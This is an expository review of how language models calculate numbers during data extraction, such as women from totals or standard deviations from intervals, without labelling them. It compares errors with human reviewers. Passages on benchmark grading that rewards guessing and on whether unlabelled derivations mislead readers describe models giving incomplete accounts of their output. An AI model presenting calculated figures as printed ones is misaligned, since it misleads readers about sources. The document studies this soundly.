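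Researchers have measured how required fields affect made-up answers and how minimum counts affect padding. These results are only indirect evidence about calculated numbers, for which the effect may be larger. A model that makes up an answer to fill a field would probably calculate one if it could, and even a model that won't make one up might calculate, since the result would be true. A small change to Usman's experiment would test this. The researcher could provide a table with 42 participants and 25 men, ask for the number of women, and count how often each format produced an unlabelled 17.

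### Grading that gives nothing for a blank

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace made-up answers partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, so a model that maximises its score should always guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

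"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

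Penalizing errors, even severely, would discourage guesses but not undisclosed derivations. The probability that 42 − 25 is 17 is practically 1, so a model would still do best by answering. Whether a calculated number is marked correct depends on whether the person who wrote the answer key calculated it too.

Two extraction benchmarks, released in February and July 2026, are both named *ExtractBench*. Both count a value in a field that should be empty as a hallucination, and the July benchmark also gives credit for correctly leaving a field empty. If the answer key has a blank for the number of women, a model that enters 17 loses points on either benchmark, even though 17 is right.

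Yun and colleagues' answer key rewards models for calculating. When a trial report gave a 95% confidence interval but no standard deviation, they calculated the standard deviation and put it in the key. For example, one report gives an average body mass index of 21.07 for 592 people, with an interval from 20.56 to 21.59. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 1.03 ÷ 3.92, or about 0.263. Multiplying this by the square root of 592 gives the key's standard deviation of 6.39. The key doesn't mark this number as calculated, and a model that returns it with no explanation is scored as correct, while one that answers "unknown" is scored as wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues likewise scored Claude's calculated numbers of women as correct.

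Later work confirms that rewards affect how often models abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderately rewarding "I don't know" during training can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Training models to reason seems to make them abstain less. Barali and Paudel cite AbstentionBench, a benchmark of unanswerable questions, on which such training lowered abstention by 24% on average. In their own side test, reasoning increased padding in two of three models.

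In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) followed up their argument with experiments on four leading models. The published code, *Reproducing the experiments*, runs 4,326 factual questions under different instructions about when to abstain. The models have no document to extract from, so the experiments have little bearing on calculated numbers.

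Right-or-wrong grading mathematically gives models an incentive to answer rather than abstain, and researchers have measured how rewards affect abstention. The claim that this grading leads models to calculate during extraction is an inference from those two results, so the evidence for it is indirect.

### Headlines that add

Models learn from text that people wrote, and people also report calculated numbers without saying so. *NumHG* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 27,746 news articles whose headlines contain exactly one number, hid that number, and asked crowd workers to work out how to get it from the article.

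| How the headline's number comes from the article | Share |
|---|---|
| Copying it | 65.00% |
| Converting a word, such as "nineteen", to digits | 17.37% |
| Writing digits in another form | 8.27% |
| Rounding | 3.10% |
| Selecting a piece of text | 1.34% |
| Subtracting | 2.15% |
| Adding | 1.73% |
| Dividing | 0.54% |
| Multiplying | 0.50% |

The first five rows are stated values and make up about 95%. The other four are derived values and make up 4.92%.

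One of these headlines is "Mexico Gunmen Kill 35". According to the article, gunmen killed 19 men at a drug rehabilitation centre in the city of Chihuahua and 16 people in another northern city. The excerpt contains other numbers, including 30 gunmen, four wounded and 55 bodies in an abandoned mine, but not 35. The workers' formula was 19 + 16. The sum is correct, but the headline doesn't show that the total covers two attacks, and someone who reads only the headline could easily picture a single massacre.

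The workers' formulas show one way to get each number, but the journalist may have got it another way. The articles come from Newser, a site that condenses stories from other outlets, so its writer could have copied the 35 from the original report. Either way, the model is trained on an article that contains 19 and 16, and a headline that contains 35 with no explanation.

Huang and colleagues also trained BART, an older summarising model, on these articles and headlines. It produced the journalist's number in 73.9% of cases where it could copy the number directly and 61.5% where it couldn't. The cases where it couldn't copy seem to include converted number words as well as arithmetic, so the result doesn't show how many sums BART learned to do. The unlabelled arithmetic in headlines has been measured, but the idea that today's models calculate during extraction because they learned from such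 text is conjecture.

### Training questions that need arithmetic

Developers also train models on question sets where some of the right answers are calculated numbers. Three well-known sets differ in the output they require.

For *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write questions about Wikipedia passages. In one passage, a painting sells for $16.3 million, above its $12 million estimate. The question was how many more dollars it sold for than the estimate, and the answer is 4300000. Another passage describes a movement that lost 75% of its 60,000 adherents. The question was how many were left, and the answer is 15000. In a sample of 350 questions, 28.8% needed subtraction and 11.7% addition, while others needed only selecting a name from the passage.

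*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) uses company reports. One question is how much of a company's 2018 revenue did not come from devices. The report gives total revenue of 110,360 million and device revenue of 5,134 million, so the answer is 105,226 million. This is the same kind of calculation as getting the number of women from the number of men.

Every question in *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) requires a calculation. One asks how the number of Garmin shares that vested (passed to their holders) changed from 2005 to 2006. The company's report gives their total value in each year and the average value of an option. The model has to write a program that divides 9,413 by 20.01 and 8,249 by 9.48, then subtracts the second result from the first.

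| Question set | Questions | Answers | What the model must produce | What earns the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 96,567 | Copied and calculated | Text from the passage or question, a number or a date | The answer |
| TAT-QA | 16,552 | 9,211 copied, 7,341 calculated or counted | The answer and its scale, such as millions | The answer and scale |
| FinQA | 8,281 | All calculated | A program with its operands and operations | The program and its result |

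DROP and TAT-QA mix copied and calculated answers and give no credit for distinguishing between them. In TAT-QA, Zhu and colleagues recorded the calculation behind each answer, but a model doesn't have to reproduce it to score. Under DROP's exact-match metric, the answer "4300000, which is 16.3 million minus 12 million" would even count as wrong because of the extra words. Chen and colleagues required models to write a program because finance needs more transparency and a model can reach the right result by chance. A model trained to write these programs would learn to show its working.

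Developers have used both mixed sets for training. *ChatQA* (2024) describes a model trained on DROP and TAT-QA, with TAT-QA included to improve the model's handling of tables and arithmetic. The training data for *xRAG* (2024) include 76,098 DROP examples, with prompts averaging 356 tokens and answers averaging fewer than four.

The wording of the training prompts may also matter. In *Effective Context Selection in LLM-based Leaderboard Generation*, Kabongo, D'Souza and Auer (2024) used prompt templates from FLAN, a public collection of training tasks. The templates for SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions whose answers can be copied from a passage, let the model reply "unanswerable". The templates for DROP, a dataset whose questions often require arithmetic, ask only for an answer based on the context. A model trained on both could learn that answering from a text includes calculating from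 it.

This evidence is indirect. Some models have been trained on the mixed question sets, but the developers of the leading commercial models don't publish full lists of their training data. Nobody seems to have trained a model with and without such questions and compared how often each version calculates during extraction.

### Why the result arrives without a label

A model that gets 17 by subtracting could add a note saying so. Claude 2 did something similar when it explained that an article gave a median instead of the mean. One reason models leave out the note is that many forms have no room for one. Usman's support tickets are the best evidence of this, since GPT-5.5 wrote a disclaimer in the text field but could not do so in the fixed list. When a field accepts only numbers, the missing note is due more to the form's design than to the model's behaviour.

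Even where there is room for an explanation, users often ask for a short answer, such as "only the number" or a percentage to one decimal place. A model that adds an explanation hasn't followed the instruction. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which small changes in wording, such as praising caution or praising confident brevity, shifted the balance between hedged answers and confidently wrong ones. This is only indirect evidence that a request for brevity also removes notes about where a number came from, because the research concerns uncertainty and a subtraction may involve none.

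Citations can also conceal a calculation. Suppose a model writes, "The placebo group had 42 participants, of whom 17 were women," and cites the article at the end of the sentence. The article prints 42 but not 17, which the model calculated. The citation applies to the whole sentence, so a reader can't tell from the sentence that only one of the numbers appears in the article. How often this happens is unknown, and whether it makes models less likely to disclose a calculation is conjecture.

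Finally, the model may have written the subtraction in a chain of thought that the software removed before showing the reader the answer. The reader then has no record that 17 was calculated.

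## When a calculated number may be credited to the source

According to Claude, the article on the psoriasis trial gives figures from which the number of women on placebo, 17, can be calculated, but it doesn't state that number. Whether the article should be credited with the 17 depends on what a citation is taken to mean. Medical reviewers, Wikipedia editors and AI researchers have all written relevant rules, which reflect three positions. One is that a source supports everything that follows from it, so a correct calculation needs no label. Another is that only a printed number counts as extracted. The third is that a model may calculate a number as long as it labels the result.

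### Whatever follows from the source

A text entails a statement if the statement has to be true whenever the text is. According to the EU register, 42 people in the psoriasis trial started on placebo and 37 of them completed the treatment period, which entails that five did not. Anyone who trusts the two printed numbers has as much reason to trust the five, provided the subtraction is right. On this view, labelling the five as calculated would not help the reader decide whether to believe it.

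A document's layout is also a poor guide to what its authors found. The register and the article describe the same people, but only the register prints the number of women in each arm. *Collecting data* (Li, Higgins and Deeks, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, treats the study rather than the report as the unit of interest. A reviewer mainly wants to know how many women took part, not which document printed the number.

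AI researchers often define support in a similar way. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies the passages behind it and an ordinary reader agrees, with a chosen level of confidence, that it is true "according to" those passages. The definition explicitly allows reasoning over several passages, including arithmetic.

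In one of their examples, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when it was released passes the test, even though the number 25 appears in the passage only as the day of the month he was born.

They list another example as a hard case. A passage gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement says the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but a reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The passage also specifies the theatrical edition only for the first film, so the total could mix editions if the other two figures are for longer ones.

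The people who applied the test were told to accept only what they could infer directly from the source, without further assumptions, and to reject anything with misleading wording or missing context. A correctly calculated number could therefore pass even if the model didn't say it was calculated. However, the rules could also exclude a number copied from the source if the model described it in a way the source didn't support. For example, one practice caption stated that a candidate in Costa Rica's 1825 election won 11 seats in San José and 8 in Cartago. The numbers came from the table, but the table didn't specify what they counted, so the correct verdict was to reject the caption because of the word "seats".

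Pairs of annotators agreed about attribution in 88–92% of comparisons, depending on the task, but Rashkin and colleagues give no separate figure for statements that need arithmetic. They also let users of the test decide how far a model may move from the source's wording.

More recent checking software applies the same idea. In *SEVA*, Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a source supports a claim, and their scoring treats "entailment" and "attributable" as synonyms. When the model rejects a claim, it must choose one of six error types: an exaggerated number, a flipped negation, an inflated scope, a shifted date, a swapped entity or a fabrication. None of them fits a correct number that the source doesn't print. The trained model rejects too many claims, so it may well reject some correct sums, but those rejections would be mistakes by the standard used in the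 paper's scoring.

Wikipedia's "no original research" policy is narrower, allowing human editors to add simple calculations but not analysis that reaches or implies a conclusion the sources don't state. An editor could presumably subtract the article's figures and write that 17 women received placebo. But if the editor added that the trial had too few women to show how well the drug works for them, that would be a new conclusion, even though it rests on the same subtraction.

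### Only what the source prints

The best argument for accepting only printed numbers is that anyone can check them against the page. Empty fields are also useful, because they show what the article didn't report. Copying also keeps later calculations consistent. If two people extract data from 20 articles and convert confidence intervals differently, the finished table mixes two methods, but an analyst can convert copied intervals all in the same way.

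Li and colleagues strongly recommend collecting outcome data in the format the article uses and transforming them afterwards if necessary. They also advise reviewers to ask what the article reports rather than what happened in the study, because an article may not fully reflect what the researchers did. For example, the question on a form should be "Did the article report that the participants were masked to the intervention?" (unaware of which treatment they received). The form should include "not reported" as an option where an answer might be missing.

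The answer also depends on the wording of the question for the psoriasis trial. The answer to "How many women took part?" is 17, but the answer to "How many women does the article report?" is "not reported". Much of the disagreement between the two positions disappears once the form makes clear which question is meant.

If reviewers only copied reported numbers, many reviews would have too little to analyse. A mandatory Cochrane standard requires reviewers to make maximal use of the data. For example, they can often calculate how many people had an outcome from the group's size and a percentage, or a standard deviation from a confidence interval. The advice to record data as reported therefore covers only the first of two steps, recording and calculating, and a user who asks a model for a finished table is asking it to do both at once.

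### Calculated, with a label

Labelling the 17 as calculated gives the reader the number and shows that the article doesn't print it. Cochrane's two steps do the same if the reviewers keep the original figures next to the converted ones. Li and colleagues describe the completed form as the historical record of where a review's data came from, and ask reviewers to note where they found each item.

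Software designers have a standard vocabulary for such records, called PROV, from W3C, which sets web standards. LinkML's *Quotation*, a page that reproduces part of the vocabulary, defines a derivation as the transformation of one thing into another, an update of it, or the construction of something new from it. DataLad's *quoted_from* defines a quotation, which is a special case of derivation, as the repeat of some or all of a text or image. PROV's "derivation" therefore includes copied numbers, which makes it broader than "derived value".

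If a model copies 42 from the article, the number is both a quotation and a derivation. If it calculates 17, the number is only a derivation, and a record that lists it as a quotation is false. Listing the copied 42 only as a derivation is true but less informative, so LinkML's *Derivation* includes the instruction to use the more specific term wherever it applies. This matters for extraction because a general link from a number to its source, such as a citation, is accurate for both copied and calculated numbers and so doesn't distinguish them.

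A label shows the reader that someone calculated the number, but it doesn't make the calculation sound. The reader may also need to know what that person assumed.

### What small calculations assume

Subtracting 25 men from 42 participants gives 17 women only if the researchers recorded everyone as a man or a woman. If they had no record of one person's sex, the number of women could be 16. Someone who has only the total and the number of men is relying on the convention in trial reporting that the remaining participants are women. A table that listed men, women and missing records would remove the doubt.

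A source entails a number if the number can't be false when everything the source prints is true. The source therefore entails that five people didn't complete treatment. It doesn't entail that 17 women received placebo, because that number could still be false, though this is unlikely. Rashkin and colleagues' test is more lenient, because it requires a chosen level of confidence rather than certainty. Most readers would probably accept "according to the article, 17 women received placebo".

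A calculation can also change what a number counts. Cochrane gives the example of 18 heart attacks among 157 patients. The source states both numbers, and 18 divided by 157 is indeed 11.5%, but that percentage can be misread as the share of patients who had a heart attack. If 12 patients had one each and three had two each, only 15 patients were affected, or 9.6%.

Averaging two group means requires a choice of weights. In another of Cochrane's examples, one group of 25 people has a mean of 32.1 and another of 22 has a mean of 28.3. The unweighted average of the two means is 30.2. Weighting each mean by its group's size gives (25 × 32.1 + 22 × 28.3) ÷ 47, or 30.3, which is the mean for all 47 people. The results are close only because the groups are similar in size.

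If the user asks for the mean across all participants and the source gives both group sizes, 30.3 follows from the source, apart from rounding. If the source doesn't give the sizes, it follows only that the overall mean lies between 28.3 and 32.1. If the user asks only for "the mean", someone has to decide whether to give each person or each group equal weight.

Calculating a standard deviation from a confidence interval involves more decisions. The 95% interval for the group of 25 runs from 30.0 to 34.2, so it is 4.2 wide. For a group this small, researchers should have used the *t* distribution, which makes the interval 4.128 standard errors wide. Dividing 4.2 by 4.128 and multiplying by the square root of 25 gives a standard deviation of 5.09. The divisor for large groups, 3.92, would give 5.36. For groups of about 60 to 100 people, researchers may have used either method. Cochrane advises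 reviewers to look for evidence of which one was used, and to use *t* when in doubt.

This assumption is about how the researchers calculated the interval. If they used the usual formula, reversing it recovers the standard deviation whatever the data look like. Cochrane recommends checking that the mean lies in the middle of the interval, as 32.1 does. In a vaccine trial, the average antibody level was 24 and the interval ran from 17 to 34, so the average was closer to the lower limit. Those researchers had calculated the interval from the logarithms of the antibody levels, so reversing the usual formula would give the wrong standard deviation.

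The article rounds the limits to one decimal place, so the true width could be anywhere from 4.1 to 4.3, and the standard deviation from 4.97 to 5.21. A model that reports 5.09 gives more precision than the source supports.

Cochrane covers several ways to fill in a missing standard deviation, and they depend on the source to very different degrees.

| What the article prints | How to get a standard deviation | What the reviewer has to assume |
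|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the group's mean | Multiply by the square root of the group's size | That the article hasn't confused standard errors with standard deviations, as some do |
| Confidence interval for the group's mean | Divide the width by 3.92 or the *t* equivalent, then multiply by the same square root | That the researchers used the usual formula on untransformed data |
| Interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the values) | Divide the width by about 1.35 | That the group is large and its values are close to a normal distribution, the bell curve |
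| Lowest and highest values | Divide the range by about four | The same bell curve, and Cochrane advises against this method |
| No measure of spread | Borrow the figure from another study | That the values in the two studies vary by about the same amount |

In the first two rows, the reviewer reverses a calculation that the researchers made. From the third row on, the reviewer estimates a value that the article's numbers don't determine, and in the last row the figure comes from another source. An article that reports an interquartile range doesn't necessarily deserve credit for a standard deviation that someone estimated from it.

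Even within one row of a table, some calculated numbers may be credited to the source and others may not. In another example, the mean score in a group of 38 people rises from 10.7 to 13.8. The mean change, 3.1, is a simple subtraction if the same people were measured both times. The standard deviation of the changes can't be calculated from the article, which gives only the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, 4.0 and 4.4. Those don't show whether everyone improved by a similar amount or some people improved a lot while others got worse.

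To calculate it, a reviewer needs the correlation *r* between people's first and second scores:

standard deviation of the changes = √(4.0² + 4.4² − 2 × *r* × 4.0 × 4.4)

Cochrane takes a correlation of 0.80 from a different study, which gives 2.68. A correlation of 0.5 would give 4.21. Both results are compatible with everything printed in the article, so neither can be credited to it. Cochrane tells reviewers to try different correlations and see whether the review's result changes. They can do that only if they know the figure was calculated using a correlation.

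### Whether an undisclosed derivation is dishonest

Whether an undisclosed calculation is dishonest depends on what the model wrote, how a reader would understand it, and whether the model intended to mislead.

If 17 women received placebo but the article doesn't print that number, "Seventeen women received placebo" is true, but "The article reports that 17 women received placebo" is false. A 17 in a table could mean either statement, depending on the column heading, so it is true under "Women" but false under "Women, as reported". Rashkin and colleagues also use context to interpret short answers. If someone asks how old Harrison was when the album came out, they read "25 years old" as a full sentence about Harrison and the album.

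Even a true entry can mislead if the table is titled "Extracted data", cites the article and consists mostly of copied numbers, because a reader will reasonably assume that the 17 also appears in the article. In their instructions, Rashkin and colleagues borrow a test from the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, based on whether a source would agree with the journalist's interpretation. The researchers who ran the trial would presumably agree that 17 women received placebo, but not that they had printed the number.

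Intent is much harder to establish. A model may be unable to report accurately how it got a number, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition showed. Claude also explained the subtraction in the psoriasis trial when someone asked, which would be unexpected if it were trying to hide it. A model that has to fill in a number-only field can't disclose the calculation there. Better evidence of deception would be a chain of thought containing "42 − 25 = 17" followed by an answer claiming that the article states 17. That could still be carelessness, but the model would have had the calculation in its context when it answered.

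In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users, whether through intentionally false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) rules out false impressions that the model intentionally creates with technically true statements or selective framing. In the same document, Anthropic asks Claude to be transparent about its confidence and reasoning.

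These rules cover misleading implications, but the prohibitions depend on intent, and they don't mention calculated numbers. A model that leaves out a label without meaning to mislead hasn't clearly broken them. It is fair to call the unlabelled 17 misleading, but the evidence doesn't support calling it a lie.

The answer also depends on the user, because OpenAI's condition is that the missing information must be material. Someone who only needs the number of women loses nothing if the model doesn't mention the subtraction, but a user studying how often medical articles report that number would wrongly count this article among those that do.

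### Labels for trivial sums

The main practical objection to labelling every calculated number is that it would give readers too many notes. In the knee-surgery test, each model filled in 384 values. If a quarter of those were calculated, labelling them would add 96 notes, most of them about subtractions that nobody doubts. Readers would probably skip them, and might miss the one explaining that a standard deviation depends on a correlation from another study.

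This is a good argument against long notes, but not against short marks. A "c" next to a calculated number adds one character. In a sentence, the model can often disclose the calculation by including the operands: "25 of the 42 participants were men, which leaves 17 women." It can save longer explanations for calculations that involve an uncertain assumption or a choice, such as how to weight two means.

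Leaving out the mark whenever a sum seems trivial would be riskier, because the model would have to judge which sums are trivial. For example, the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films are easy to add, but the total is correct only if all three figures are for the same edition.

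## How calculated numbers go wrong, and how often

When a model calculates a number, it can misread any of the operands or take them from the wrong place, just as it can when copying a number. It can also choose the wrong calculation or carry out the right one incorrectly. Several studies have counted such errors, but none counted undisclosed calculations.

### Five ways to get a mean wrong

Suppose a trial compares two doses of a drug with a placebo and scores patients' wellbeing out of 100. The 30 patients on the low dose average 52, and the 90 on the high dose average 64. A form has a field for the mean score of everyone who took the drug. The low-dose scores add up to 1,560 and the high-dose scores to 5,760, so the mean is 7,320 ÷ 120 = 61.

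| Error | Reported mean | How the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 62 | It sets up 7,320 ÷ 120 and gets the division wrong |
| Right arithmetic on the wrong operands | 60.3 | It weights the low dose by the 40 patients who joined that arm instead of the 30 whose scores the article reports |
| Wrong operation | 58 | It averages 52 and 64 without weighting them |
| False precision | 61.00 | It adds decimal places that two whole-number means can't support |
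| A different number in the source | 61 | It calculates, although the article prints an overall mean of 59.7, adjusted for age |

Anyone who redid the division would see that 62 is wrong, but the arithmetic behind the other four results is correct. All five lie between 52 and 64, so none looks out of place.

Arithmetic errors seem to be rare in models that reason before they answer. *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks* (Nowroozi, Bondarenko and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on six tasks, with 300 radiology reports per task. In one task, the model had to decide whether a patient's bile duct was too wide. The limit was 6 mm up to the age of 60 and rose by 0.1 mm for each year after that, so it was 7.5 mm for a 75-year-old. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got at least 99% right on every task. Neither it nor the older o1-mini made any apparent mathematical errors. The better models'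 remaining mistakes mostly concerned medical knowledge, such as mistaking an image series number for a measurement or using the width of a different bile duct.

Smaller models did worse when they had to give only the answer. Llama 3.1 8B found the lowest bone-density score in 98.7% of reports when it could answer freely, but in only 37.3% when it had to reply with a single number. Part of that drop may be due to formatting, because any extra text counted as an error. GPT-5-mini and o1-mini did equally well under both conditions.

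Choosing the right operands is harder. *Evaluating LLM-Based Extraction of Meta-Analytic Data from Scientific Papers*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Gulikers, 2026), tested how well four recent models extracted means, standard deviations and group sizes from 56 papers on learning with social robots. On 17 of the papers, the models kept returning the wrong rows and scored between 0.40 and 0.48 on F1, a measure that falls with both missing and wrong values and has a maximum of 1. When Gulikers told them which group, outcome and time each row should describe, the scores rose to between 0.77 and 0.89. The gain is probably larger than it would be for typical papers, because Gulikers picked papers on which the models had failed and thinks the original prompt encouraged them to return too many rows. Still, the models could read most of the numbers once told which ones to read,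 a choice that a model has to make for every operand when it calculates.

*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT* describes a similar pattern, in which the customised model's wrong entries usually came from another part of the source paper. For example, it reported the sample at the start of a study as the sample at follow-up. A model that used such a number as a weight would get something like the 60.3 in the table. In financial reports, models also attach numbers to the wrong entity.

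People make operand errors too. Gulikers checked the models against data that researchers had extracted for an earlier meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. In one entry, someone had converted a standard error to a standard deviation using the wrong group size, 32, and got 8.0327. Gulikers corrected this to 6.3504. The two results imply a standard error of 1.42 and a correct group size of 20.

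Even the corrected entry may have false precision. If the paper rounded the standard error to 1.42, the standard deviation could be anywhere from 6.33 to 6.37, so the last two digits of 6.3504 are not meaningful. Errors this small rarely affect an analysis, and in Gulikers's scoring, means and standard deviations for text and tables counted as correct if they were within 1% of the reference.

The wrong operation can be hard to spot, even for the person who writes the answer key. One of the robot papers reported results for boys and girls separately, and the models had to combine them into one group. The standard deviation in the answer key was the average of the two groups' standard deviations. The models often used a formula that also accounts for the groups' means and sizes, and Gulikers lists the mismatch among the models' failures.

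The models had the better method. Suppose both dose arms in the trial above have a standard deviation of 15. Averaging gives 15 for the merged group too, but its scores are more spread out than that because the arms' means are 12 points apart. The full calculation adds a term for that gap:

√[(29 × 15² + 89 × 15² + (30 × 90 ÷ 120) × 12²) ÷ 119] = 15.8

When a source prints a different number from the one the model calculated, both may be correct. The 61 is the plain average of the patients' scores, and the 59.7 is an estimate adjusted for age. A user who asked what the article reports should get 59.7. A model could miss that number if the results for each arm are in a table and the overall mean appears several pages later. Some sources contradict themselves. Gulikers found inconsistencies in two of the 56 papers, such as a sample size that differed between two places. A calculated number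 may then match one printed number and contradict the other.

### From one cell to a pooled result

The unweighted mean of 58 is three points too low, which can be enough to change a conclusion. Suppose 120 patients on placebo average 55, with a standard deviation of 16. With the correct mean of 61, the drug's benefit is 61 − 55 = 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 10.0. With 58, the benefit falls to 3 points and the interval runs from −1.0 to 7.0. That interval includes zero, so a reader could no longer rule out that the drug has no effect.

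A reviewer then pools this trial with another that found a benefit of 2 points with the same standard error. A pooled result is a weighted average of the trials' results, and these two trials get equal weight.

| Mean that the model reports | Benefit in this trial | Benefit in the other trial | Pooled benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 (weighted) | 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 1.2 to 6.8 |
| 58 (unweighted) | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | −0.3 to 5.3 |

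The pooled result is off by half the original error because the trial has half the weight. Among ten equally weighted trials, the same mistake would shift the result by only 0.3 points. Gulikers points out that errors in group sizes mainly affect a study's weight and the uncertainty of its result, while errors in means and standard deviations directly affect the estimated benefit.

The pooled analysis is unlikely to expose the mistake. Reviewers look for trials whose results differ sharply from the rest, but the error brings these two trials' results closer together, from 6 and 2 to 3 and 2. If the model also averaged the standard deviations and reported 15, the trial would get about 5% more weight than it should. A note in the cell reading "(52 + 64) ÷ 2" would have let the reviewer see that the group sizes were missing from the calculation.

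### Models and people adding up trial arms

The best evidence on calculation during extraction favours the models. *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used 1,020 abstracts of randomised trials in rheumatology. Two health professionals independently recorded how many patients each trial had randomised, and a third settled disagreements. Eight open models, each with fewer than 10 billion parameters, did the same task. Some abstracts stated the total, while others gave only the sizes of the arms, so the reader had to add them up.

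| Who extracted the number | Loss of accuracy when the abstract required a calculation |
|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 23 percentage points |
| Two reviewers and an adjudicator | About 3 points (99.9% to 97%) |
| One small model | 3 to 6 points |
| Several models that had to agree | Less than 1 point |

The researchers accepted a joint answer only if enough models gave exactly the same number. When they required agreement from four of five models, they got an answer for about 90% of the abstracts, and about 99% of those answers were right.

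The reference answers depended partly on the models. When at least four models agreed on an answer that differed from the human one, a fourth reviewer checked the abstract with access to the models' explanations. The reviewer checked 45 abstracts this way and sided with the models on 18. These revisions lowered the accuracy of the adjudicated human answers by about 3 points on abstracts that required a calculation, so they can account for at most about 3 of the 23 points that single reviewers lost.

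Other studies also found human errors. Gulikers corrected 14 of the 965 reference values, and at least five of those errors arose when someone derived a standard deviation from another statistic. In two cases, the person had used the full length of an error bar instead of half. Gartlehner's *AI data extraction* reports that Claude 2 found 21 minor errors among 160 human entries in the test that included the psoriasis trial. One, probably a typing error, was a standard deviation of 1.1 that should have been 11.1. A calculation that used it would also have been wrong.

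This is a strong case for letting models calculate. If models were only allowed to copy numbers, people would have to do the sums, and people working alone were much worse at them than models that anyone can run on a good home computer. Current leading models are far more capable than those eight.

The result from Courvoisier and colleagues is weaker support for letting models calculate without showing their work. They asked for an explanation before the number, so the models could write out the addition first and a reader could check it. The result doesn't show how well the same models would do in a form with only a number field, where Llama 3.1 8B did badly on radiology reports. Adding numbers across study arms is also about the easiest calculation in extraction, although the model still has to pick out the right arms.

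### Errors in six working reviews

For a broader range of data, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of working in six ongoing systematic reviews. In one, people extracted the data without AI. In the other, one of three versions of Claude extracted the data first and a person checked the result. The reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 data items. Adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced an entry looked up any disagreement in the article. Accuracy was 91.0% with AI and 89.0% without. Gartlehner breaks down the errors by type, as shares of all items:

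| Type of error | AI-assisted | Human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Incorrect calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Incorrect calculations affected about 65 items with AI and 84 without, a small difference. The 0.7% measures Claude's output after a person had checked it, so it isn't the model's own error rate. The checker may have corrected some of Claude's mistakes and introduced new ones.

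The 0.7% is a share of all items, not of calculations, and many items, such as a study's design or country, need no calculation. If one item in ten needed one, about 7% of the calculations would have been wrong, and if one in fifty did, 35% would have been. The error rate per calculation is unknown because the number of calculations is unknown.

The 0.5% of fabricated data in the human-only group is odd, because people rarely invent trial results. Some of these entries may have been typing errors or numbers from another paper. Others could have been derived values that the adjudicators couldn't reconstruct, though this is a guess.

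### Alloy recipes

Models did worse when they had to work out the composition of alloys. In *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models*, Sundaram, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, to extract compositions from 85 articles. They compared the results with the tables in a published review and counted 49 hallucinations.

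Alloy papers often give a recipe, and the reader has to calculate the composition from it. One example is Alx(CoCrCuFeMnNiTiV), where aluminium makes up 11.1%, 20% or 80% of the atoms. For the 20% version, the model has to subtract 20 from 100 and divide the remaining 80 equally among the eight other metals, which gives 10% each. If it misread the 20 as a ratio, with 20 aluminium atoms for every atom of each other metal, it would get 71% aluminium without making any arithmetic mistake.

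| Cause of the hallucination | Cases |
|---|---|
| Errors in calculating proportions, or other ways of reporting a composition | 29 |
| Wrong substitution of one element for another | 15 |
| Elements that the article didn't mention | 5 |

The 29 cases include both calculation errors and unusual notations, and the breakdown doesn't separate the two. Ten of the hallucinations correspond to compositions that were already wrong in the review article. The figure of 29 out of 49 is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often the models calculated a composition correctly.

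Some errors came from a missing calculation. When the models extracted data from tables, 28 of 32 hallucinations involved how a paper wrote its compositions. Some papers used percentages by weight, while the database needed percentages of atoms. For example, the alloy name Ti-6Al-4V means 6% aluminium by weight, but aluminium atoms are lighter than titanium atoms, so they make up about 10% of the atoms. A model that copied the 6 into the database would be wrong, even though the source prints that number.

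Sundaram and colleagues attribute many of the errors in the text to multi-step arithmetic, for which their prompt had no worked demonstrations. They also instructed the models to answer in a single word, which left no room for working. The results show the risks of that setup more than what models can do in late 2026.

### Why these rates miss undisclosed derivations

All of these studies count wrong answers, but an undisclosed calculation often gives the right answer. Suppose two models each extract 1,000 numbers. One calculates five of them without saying so, and the other calculates 300. If all the calculations are correct, both models have a calculation error rate of zero.

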